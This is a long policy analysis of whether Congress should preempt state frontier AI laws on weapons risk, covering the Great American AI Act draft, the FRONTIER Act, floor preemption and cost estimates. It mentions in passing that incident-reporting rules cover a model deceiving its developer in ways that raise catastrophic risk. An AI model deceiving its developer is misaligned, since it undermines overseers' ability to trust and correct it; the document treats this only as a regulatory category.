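Federal pressure limits how many states pass frontier AI laws. The White House wrote to Utah legislators to oppose HB 286, a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, and Utah did not join the three states with frontier laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 29 states that had enacted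 AI laws of any kind by July 1, down from 39 a year earlier. The pressure may explain only part of the fall, because some legislatures were still in session and Brennen found no simple link between the fall and party or the amount of broadband money at stake. States also shifted towards child safety and data centres, which the order had exempted from its call for preemption. Those exemptions would make frontier safety a less attractive subject for legislatures that want to avoid a fight with Washington.

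An interstate compact would bind states more firmly than copied laws. Participating states would enact the same agreement, and could use it to set up a joint testing office, share confidential reports and prevent any member from changing the terms alone. Smaller states could gain access to expertise they couldn't afford by themselves. But every member's legislature would have to agree to the text, which takes time. The Constitution also requires Congress to consent to compacts that would increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government's. A compact to control the release of frontier models might well do that, in which case the states would still need Congress to act.

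## The case for one federal rulebook that replaces state laws

Some people want Congress to regulate frontier AI and bar the states from doing so. The White House has pursued this since 2025. So has the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Their main ally in the House has been Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who spent months negotiating a bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

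Supporters of a single federal rulebook have different reasons. The administration worries most about competition with other countries. In a statement in Citizens Against Government Waste's *White House Releases Framework for AI*, it warned that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation and the country's ability to lead in AI. CCIA emphasises money. Obernolte and Trahan argue from fairness as well as business in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough" and point out that companies build the most advanced systems in one state while people use them in all 50.

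### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to CBRN weapons, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Weapons risk is a matter of national security, and only the federal government has the information and capacity to handle it.
2. A frontier model is one product that its developer sells everywhere, so any state's rule for it is in effect a national rule.
3. When states impose different duties on that product, developers spend effort on compliance that makes nobody safer.
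4. Congress should therefore write one set of rules and displace the states' rules on the same subject.

The national security premise is the strongest. During the debate over California's SB 1047, a Lawfare article asked how state legislators without access to classified intelligence could weigh safety rules against the harm to a strategically important industry. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, opposes most preemption proposals, but he concedes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the federal government has orders of magnitude more expertise and resources for complex regulation than any state.

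Events in June 2026 also support the premise. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. No state has a comparable power. The concern was hacking rather than weapons, and Bullock complains that officials improvised with powers Congress had designed for other purposes. That complaint supports a federal statute whether or not the decision was right.

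The claim that a model is one product is also hard to dispute. Supporters of state law rely on it when they argue that California can protect the whole country. Supporters of a federal rulebook conclude instead that Congress should set the rules, because people in Ohio elect members of Congress but not California legislators.

Neither point shows that Congress must displace state laws, since it could pass a strong federal floor instead. The case for displacing them depends mainly on the premise about cost. That premise applies to safety as well as commerce, because few people are qualified to judge whether a model's biological advice is dangerous, and adapting the same report for several state offices would waste their time. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter, goes further and calls regulatory fragmentation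 a threat to national security.

### The moratorium, the executive order and the White House framework

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws would have put almost nothing in their place. In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except generally applicable laws and laws that make AI easier to deploy. Negotiators cut the period to five years at one point, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision.

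*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) interprets the vote as a clear rejection of the moratorium, but also describes persistent pressure to centralise authority. The vote is weaker evidence of how senators would respond to a ban that came with federal rules.

LawAI notes that there is a respectable precedent for preemption without regulation. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, Congress reduced federal control of airlines' rates, routes and services and barred states from imposing their own rules, because it expected competition to serve passengers better. The moratorium was far broader, and the analogy is especially poor for weapons risk. Passengers can switch from an expensive airline to another, but most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker.

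After the moratorium failed, President Trump turned to executive power. Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the text of Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025. Besides the litigation task force and the threat to broadband money, the order told agencies to consider making other grants conditional on states' not enforcing AI laws that conflict with federal policy. It also set up two steps that could affect the frontier laws more directly. The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The Federal Communications Commission then had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Disclosure is most of what California's SB 53 requires. (Whether an executive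 order can displace state law at all is another matter.)

The order gives three reasons for acting against state laws, but only its complaint that states regulate beyond their borders clearly applies to the frontier laws. It also says a patchwork of laws is hard on start-ups, but most duties in the frontier laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Its third objection is to laws that force "ideological bias" into models, such as a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which has nothing to do with weapons. The order exempts some state laws from its call for preemption, but not those on catastrophic risk.

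Little of this happened on time. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, found that of the agencies with a March deadline, only the Justice Department had met it by late June. The department set up its task force in January. In April, it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, and a court blocked enforcement. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks such lawsuits cannot create a national standard, because each one challenges a single law and the plaintiffs must prove it is unconstitutional.

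The administration then went back to Congress with the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 20, which asked for a law to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their powers to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*, while the law firm Alston & Bird's summary describes a request to preempt state laws that regulate AI development. On frontier models, the administration wanted national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and to plan for the risks in consultation with developers. These measures would help the government anticipate weapons risks but would not require developers to address them. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticises the four-page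 framework as thin on details.

### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and general laws and common-law claims such as product liability would still apply.

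In exchange, large developers would take on federal duties, many of which the drafters copied from SB 53. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, they would have to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. CAISI would receive up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could pay technical experts above the normal federal pay scale. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million.

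The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws in detail. The main differences for weapons risk are below, with the strictest state rule in each case.

| | Strictest state rule | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 15 days |
| Theft of a dangerous model's weights | Reportable once someone is hurt | Reportable before anyone is hurt |
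| Independent audit | Yearly from 2028 (Illinois) | Every six months, starting within a year of enactment |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the act | Compliance, and whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Who approves auditors | Nobody | CAISI, through licences |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

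The audit is the most important change. Suppose again that a developer finds before release that its model gives beginners serious uplift, but its framework still permits release. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the company had followed its framework. Under the draft, an auditor would also have to judge whether the framework itself reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and would send the findings to CAISI. State attorneys general could also request them.

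Bullock points out that CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but that the draft does not clearly require the developer to act on the auditor's criticism. The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This immunity would remove one reason for auditors to be careful, though CAISI could still revoke their licences.

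The draft is weaker than state law in some respects. Its definition of a critical safety incident leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer, the one early warning that the state laws require companies to report. It protects whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal AI law, whereas California also protects safety staff who report a serious danger that breaks no law. An employee who believed that a lawful release would help people make weapons could have no federal protection, which seems a bad gap.

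It was also unclear how long the bargain would last. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audit and transparency duties would expire after three years along with the freeze. Obernolte's summary mentions an expiry date only for the freeze. If the report is right, both sides of the bargain would lapse together unless Congress acted again.

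The draft pleased few people. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies, and a commission of House Democrats said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since proposed turning it into a federal floor.

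### What differing state laws cost

In the best-known estimate, *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA calculates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. Of that, $39 billion would come from cheaper contractors and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

For the contractors, CCIA starts from the $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services over ten years. It assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 percent:

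0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

CCIA gives no evidence for the 20 percent figure. The formula also works only if the new users make up 20 percent of all the workers. If half the workers would have used AI anyway and uniform rules raised that number by a fifth, the new users would be 10 percent of the workers and the saving would be about $20 billion.

The much bigger problem with the tax figure is that it credits preemption with the entire economic gain projected from AI, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. CCIA based the figure on Arnon (2025), *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model that estimates the effect of AI, not of preemption. The study projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, and CCIA multiplied the extra GDP by 17.3 percent, the average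 share of GDP that the federal government collects.

Arnon's own "very preliminary" estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, which is less than CCIA attributes to preemption alone. If CCIA had assumed that preemption accounts for a fifth of the tax gain, in line with its assumption about adoption, its $561 billion figure would fall to about $112 billion. An earlier version published six months before, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), used different economic forecasts and gave a total of up to $269 billion. The estimates show that preemption could be worth a lot if state laws greatly slow the adoption of AI, but they provide no evidence that the laws do.

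The estimate has almost nothing to do with weapons. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which had become law when its data was last updated on July 10. No governor had signed a frontier law by then, so none of the three is among the 131. The frontier laws also do not require a model to behave differently in different states, which is the problem in CCIA's examples. CCIA imagines a consulting firm that must certify one model for California and another for New York, or that cannot let staff in two states use the same tool.

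CSIS's comparison of frontier rules is better evidence of how much those laws diverge. It covers nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, companies' voluntary commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and every US bill covers CBRN weapons. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with later bills moving towards California's text after it became law.

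This agreement is weaker evidence that the rules are good, because many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped draft them, and CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum common denominator. The cost argument doesn't depend on why the rules agree, since shared wording saves developers work.

The largest differences CSIS found are between the United States and Europe. The EU's strictest rules start at a tenth of SB 53's computing-power threshold and cover additional risks, such as large-scale manipulation. A federal rulebook would leave those differences in place, so a company that sells its models in Europe would still have to follow two sets of rules.

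The remaining differences between states do cost companies money. CSIS lists Illinois's deadline for incident reports as 15 days, while the Future of Privacy Forum gives 72 hours, the figure in the enacted law. If specialists can disagree about a deadline, companies will need lawyers to check such details, but this is a small expense for a large developer. Such a company might well spend more under the Great American AI Act than under all three state laws, because it would have to pay for two audits a year instead of one. The extra audits could be worth the money, but the case for the draft would then rest on better rules rather than savings.

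The cost argument is more convincing as a forecast than as a description of the present. The Carnegie Endowment found in September 2025 that the chaos critics feared from conflicting state rules had not materialised, but it considered the case for federal regulation strongest for model development. Michigan's pending bill shows how state rules could begin to diverge. It would cover developers that spend more than $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million over a year, whereas California's law uses the number of operations and the company's revenue. A company could therefore be covered in Michigan but not in California. CSIS thinks the bill may move closer to other states' laws before it passes, as earlier bills did.

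### Losing the only binding rules

A federal ceiling risks removing the only binding rules that exist. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the draft would turn the floor that states have set into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

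The moratorium fails this test. On paper, the Great American AI Act comes close to passing it for weapons risk, and Bullock argues that its federal rules would be a significant improvement. Under SB 53, he writes, xAI can comply by publishing a framework that describes its safeguards in cursory terms. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these frameworks. He also expects auditors in Illinois to compete to cause the least trouble for the companies that pay them, and thinks federal licences and rules on conflicts of interest could prevent this.

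The government might not use these powers. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If his department wrote weak rules, the stronger state rules would be gone and little would have replaced them. Trahan's office replies that state attorneys general could also enforce the federal law, so the federal government would not be a single point of failure. This is a good answer to the worry that the federal government might fail to sue, but it does much less about weak rules, because attorneys general could not write stricter ones.

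### Where development ends and use begins

Bullock objects mainly to the scope of the freeze. The draft defines "development" as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. No existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody knows exactly how courts would read it. Bullock expects them to look at a law's practical effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, a state law about the *use* of AI might be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trains its models.

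On this reading, the freeze would reach well beyond catastrophic risk. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law. It might also displace state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots. Trahan's office gives a much shorter list. It says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. But Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

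The same uncertainty would affect new state laws on weapons. Suppose a state required any chatbot available to its residents to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. If a developer could comply by adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers, the law would look like a rule about deployment. If filters proved too easy to get around and the developer had to retrain the model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development. The law's validity could depend on which safeguard worked. The freeze would not block a state law on who may buy made-to-order DNA, because that law would not regulate AI models.

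Bullock is more worried about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Models' advice on laboratory work became more accurate between 2025 and 2026 alone, so three years is a long time. Trahan's office says the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject, and the Commerce Department could update some definitions in the meantime. But Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws, and a temporary framework could easily become permanent.

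Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, in which Congress replaced state laws on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects. He thinks most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral. According to Jung, Anthropic takes a similar position on scope and has argued that courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of state authority. A narrow exchange would fit the national security argument well, because it would move the regulation of weapons risk to the level of government best equipped to deal with it. It would do little for CCIA, because nearly all of the 131 laws behind its $600 billion estimate would remain in force.

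## The case for a federal minimum that states may exceed

Supporters of a federal floor want binding national rules for frontier developers that states remain free to add to. They accept much of the case for national regulation, but disagree with the White House and CCIA about what happens if the federal rules are weak or fall behind the technology. Under a floor, a state could respond without waiting for Congress.

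Brad Carson, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state law would be a "generational mistake" because state lawmakers have acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said at a December debate that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them in national law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

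Representative Lori Trahan came to this position recently. When she and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, they promised a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). On November 19, sixteen days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand.

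### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) reworks the frontier-safety part of the Great American AI Act draft. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
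| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

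State laws define large developers by revenue alone, so they can miss a laboratory that has raised billions but sells little. The bill's spending test would cover such a laboratory. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI development in three years would count as large in California but not under the bill. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a strange choice when training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper.

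The bill keeps California's casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk and adds cyber weapons to the four CBRN categories. It also replaces California's phrase "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". This removes the argument over how expert the help must be, but once one company has released a model that gives dangerous help, its competitors could argue that such help is now publicly available. The bill blocks this argument for *information*, which counts as public only if people can get it from something other than a foundation model. It has no matching rule for assistance. A court might read the two clauses together, but it would be safer for Congress to fix the wording.

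All large developers would need a yearly audit to check that they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. The Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so a company could no longer comply by publishing a vague one.

An "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary would also check very large developers, reporting at least every six months on whether each had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. The Under Secretary would receive both the verifier's report and its opinion of the response.

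The bill gives verifiers access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems, and makes their assessment continuous, but it stops short of putting evaluators permanently inside the companies. If a verifier learned between reports that a model had become more dangerous than the verifier had thought, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary.

**The standard of safety.** The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This compares total benefits with total risk, which is a weaker test than it may sound. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $1 trillion catastrophe:

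expected loss = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The model passes, because $50 billion is more than $10 billion. If a further safeguard cost $200 million and halved the chance of catastrophe, it would save $5 billion in expected losses, 25 times its cost, but the company could meet the standard without it. A better test would be whether each additional safeguard is worth its cost. Verifiers would also have to estimate the 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and no study of uplift has measured anything close to that.

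Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois. Such incidents would include the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The June draft did not cover this kind of deception.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. No state law on frontier models includes a comparable power.

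This would also become the only way federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used export controls for that purpose, as they arguably did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the model's developer could ask a court to stop them.

Suppose a developer finds before release that its model gives beginners serious uplift. Under California's SB 53, it could release the model if its framework allowed that. Under the FRONTIER Act, its verifier could recommend stronger safeguards and, if it thought the danger imminent, would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then block the release but would not have to, and if the Secretary did nothing, the company might be able to go ahead. The bill's verification section penalizes failures such as not hiring a verifier or withholding records,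 and the bill leaves the Under Secretary to write the rules on when corrections are compulsory.

The most obvious gap concerns whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that employees would have no way to report violations. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* explains more precisely that any member of the public, including an employee, could report a safety incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but that the bill drops the June draft's protection against retaliation, so an employee might be fired for reporting.

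Even so, LawAI's Charlie Bullock, who criticised the June draft at length, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He still wanted some flaws fixed. The bill would have displaced state law on catastrophic risk, so his praise shows that the federal duties can appeal even to someone who opposes most preemption.

### Turning section 9 into a floor

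Section 9(b) of the July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. This ban is much narrower than the June draft's freeze on laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but it has no end date, while the freeze would have ended after three years.

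The text does not define a "new" obligation, so a state could argue that the clause does not apply to laws already in force. The sponsors plainly intend otherwise, since the summary of the July bill on Trahan's official website gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

The July version has two further problems. First, section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a federal framework, so state framework duties could lapse up to a year before the federal ones began. Second, the ban on state incident reporting covers incidents involving any AI model, but the bill requires reports only about frontier models. A state could not require the developer of a small, specialised biology model to report the model's theft, and the bill would not require it either.

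Trahan's November outline replaces section 9(b) with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave more protective ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

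Suppose a state requires every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an auditor before each release to judge whether the model's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. This is stricter than the federal rule, under which a very large developer's verifier reports every six months, which could be well after a release, and nobody has to judge whether a merely large developer's safeguards are adequate.

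The July text would bar this law because outside audits are one of the three areas, even though the law is stricter and covers companies the federal verifiers would never visit. Under a federal minimum, the law would remain in force and the companies would have to satisfy both governments. The table compares this law with some other possible state rules.

| State rule | July text | Floor |
|---|---|---|
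| Audit of biological safeguards before each release | Barred | Stands |
| Incident reports within 15 days | Barred | Gives way to the federal 72 hours |
| Compliance audit every three months, by auditors who need no expertise in AI safety | Barred | Open to dispute |
| Protection of whistleblowers from retaliation | Probably stands | Stands |
| Ban on releasing a model that gives serious uplift | Possibly stands | Probably stands |

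The last row is surprising because Section 9 would prevent a state from requiring a developer to disclose its test results or get official approval for a release, but might not prevent the state from banning the release of dangerous models outright. Such a ban is not obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A developer would argue that it conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and might win. Still, the clause seems badly designed, because it blocks the milder rules and may permit an outright ban.

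### Who decides what is "more protective"

The third row raises the hardest question about a floor, because somebody has to decide whether audit frequency or auditor competence matters more. The state's audits would be more frequent than the federal ones, but the federal bill requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety.

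By default, a court would decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal minimum, after a developer had sued. Congress has used other methods. The federal health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 let "more stringent" state laws stand and list criteria for judging stringency. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, on financial privacy, has a federal agency determine whether a state's protection is greater. Having the Commerce Department decide for AI laws would be quicker than litigation, and the department would have the technical staff to do it. But an administration that disliked state AI laws could then find that hardly any of them were more protective, which would in effect turn the federal minimum into a maximum.

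The outcome also depends on whether a judge compares whole laws or single provisions. Utah's HB 286 failed this year after White House opposition. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have given developers 15 days to report an incident and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The reporting deadline is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, but the right to sue is stronger than anything in that act. If HB 286 had passed, a judge comparing whole laws might have struck down the whistleblower protection because of the slow deadline. Comparing provision by provision would keep the stronger rule from each law, but it would make more work for companies and their lawyers.

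A law that gives people more control over their medical records generally protects them more, but a law that makes companies publish more about how they test models for biological risks might not, because details of how testers got dangerous help from a model could help an attacker. If a state allowed fewer redactions than the federal act, its law would be more transparent but possibly less protective, and a judge without access to classified information would have difficulty telling whether it was. Congress could avoid much of this problem by listing particular duties that states may strengthen, for example by requiring more frequent audits or faster reporting.

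### The objection that differences would remain

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks the trade group whether a federal floor would leave industry with the same patchwork it has now. The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that the objective is a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. A floor would harmonise rules only partly, because states could no longer be laxer than the federal government but could still be stricter in 50 different ways.

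For frontier safety, the burden of differing state laws is probably modest, since a company can usually follow the strictest rule. California's and Illinois's laws also let a federal standard replace some or all of their own requirements. A federal minimum would leave those provisions intact, so some of the differences might disappear without preemption.

Contradictory rules are a bigger problem than strict ones. Schruers gave the example of laws that make websites verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Butler answers that ordinary conflict preemption would resolve direct disagreements between state and federal law. That is true, but it would not help a developer caught between two states whose rules were each compatible with federal law. If one state required a company to publish a test result and another banned publishing it for security reasons,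 the company could not obey both. None of the current frontier laws conflict in this way.

The economic objection is stronger. Because developers usually sell one model nationally, the strictest state could end up setting the rule for everyone, and a federal floor would not stop that state from going too far. In the earlier numerical example, a floor would let a state that bore only 5 percent of a safeguard's cost adopt it, even though the country would lose $400 million on balance.

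How much this should count depends on whether states are more likely to make rules that are too costly or too weak. So far, states have been cautious about regulating, and both New York and California weakened their frontier rules before those took effect. One state could still impose very costly rules, but the record gives more reason to worry about rules that are too weak.

Even some defenders of state power would leave weapons risks to the federal government. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told the December panel that states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he also plans to reintroduce HB 286, whose main duties concern frontier developers. The two positions are consistent if the state law is a stopgap, which is roughly how a federal minimum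 would treat it.

### Why a national copy of SB 53 would add little

The value of a federal minimum depends on what it requires. Because the largest developers already comply with SB 53, a bill that copied it would be the easiest to pass but would change very little. It would add federal enforcement and send incident reports to officials who could do more with them, but like SB 53, it would not set a required level of safety.

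Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in November, wants federal law to go further than SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists independently verified safety standards among his proposals, with fines for companies that violate them. SB 53 was what California could pass after Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, and there is no particular reason to think it is also the right minimum for the country.

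The best argument for a modest floor is that it does less damage than a modest ceiling. Illinois would lose its audits if Congress set a ceiling at the level of SB 53, but would keep them under a floor at that level, and Congress could raise the minimum later. However, Congress might treat the subject as settled once it had passed any law.

### Stronger federal designs

Through disclosure, the public learns what a company found when it tested its own model. Two other proposals would let the government find dangers the company missed or act on those it found.

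In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to take part before deploying them. The department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight, which would have to cover continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Senate has not debated the bill on the floor.

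The choice of department matters for CBRN risk because the Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons. The bill provides for classified testing, so government specialists could check a model's answers against secrets that the company's own staff may not lawfully see. A company without this knowledge may not recognise a dangerous nuclear answer, and a disclosure rule cannot make it report what it has not recognised. The bill's weakness is that companies must take part in the tests to deploy a model, but need not pass them. A company whose model did badly would face pressure from officials who knew the results, and perhaps a new law later.

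Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders, and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

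Outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a power to block training would each address weapons risks in ways that disclosure cannot. Outside testers have less reason than the developer to interpret a doubtful result generously, which matters when a judgment rests on a handful of experts. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see a dangerous ability emerge during training, before the model is released. A power to block training could prevent a dangerous model from being made, which would leave no weights to steal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also stop development, but only after the Secretary had decided that the risk was imminent.

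The 60-day waiting period would give testers time before a model passed on its abilities to a stronger successor, but 60 days is short for biological testing. In the largest laboratory trial of uplift, the sessions alone took 56 days and the whole project took more than a year. Testers could complete knowledge tests, expert red-teaming and perhaps a small, well-prepared laboratory study within the wait, but they could not organise a large trial from scratch.

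Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Fixed costs such as mandatory testing weigh more on a small company than on Anthropic, and a government that can block training could favour some firms over others. But the waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It would apply to companies with much stronger models than before, so it would slow the leaders, including Anthropic, while their competitors caught up.

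### Will Congress act?

Congress has sometimes preempted state technology laws quickly, usually when a strict law was about to cost a national industry money. In 2003, California passed a law that would have banned most marketing email to people who had not agreed to receive it. Two weeks before the law was due to take effect, President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaced most state spam laws. The act let companies send marketing email until the recipient opted out.

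Temporary preemption can also become permanent. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

In other cases, Congress could not agree and the states passed their own laws. California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches in 2002. By 2018, all 50 states had one, but Congress still had not passed a general one. A broad federal privacy bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor, partly because Californians objected that it would weaken their state's privacy law.

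The closest precedents for weapons differ on whether states may exceed federal rules. Federal law largely bars states from regulating the safety of nuclear power plants, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1983, and gives that job to a specialised federal agency. Congress decided in 2007 that states could set stricter security rules for high-risk chemical plants than the federal ones, unless the two actually conflicted. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that barring states from exceeding federal rules is easier to defend where a capable federal regulator already exists. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary does not exist yet, which is a reason to start with a federal minimum that states may exceed.

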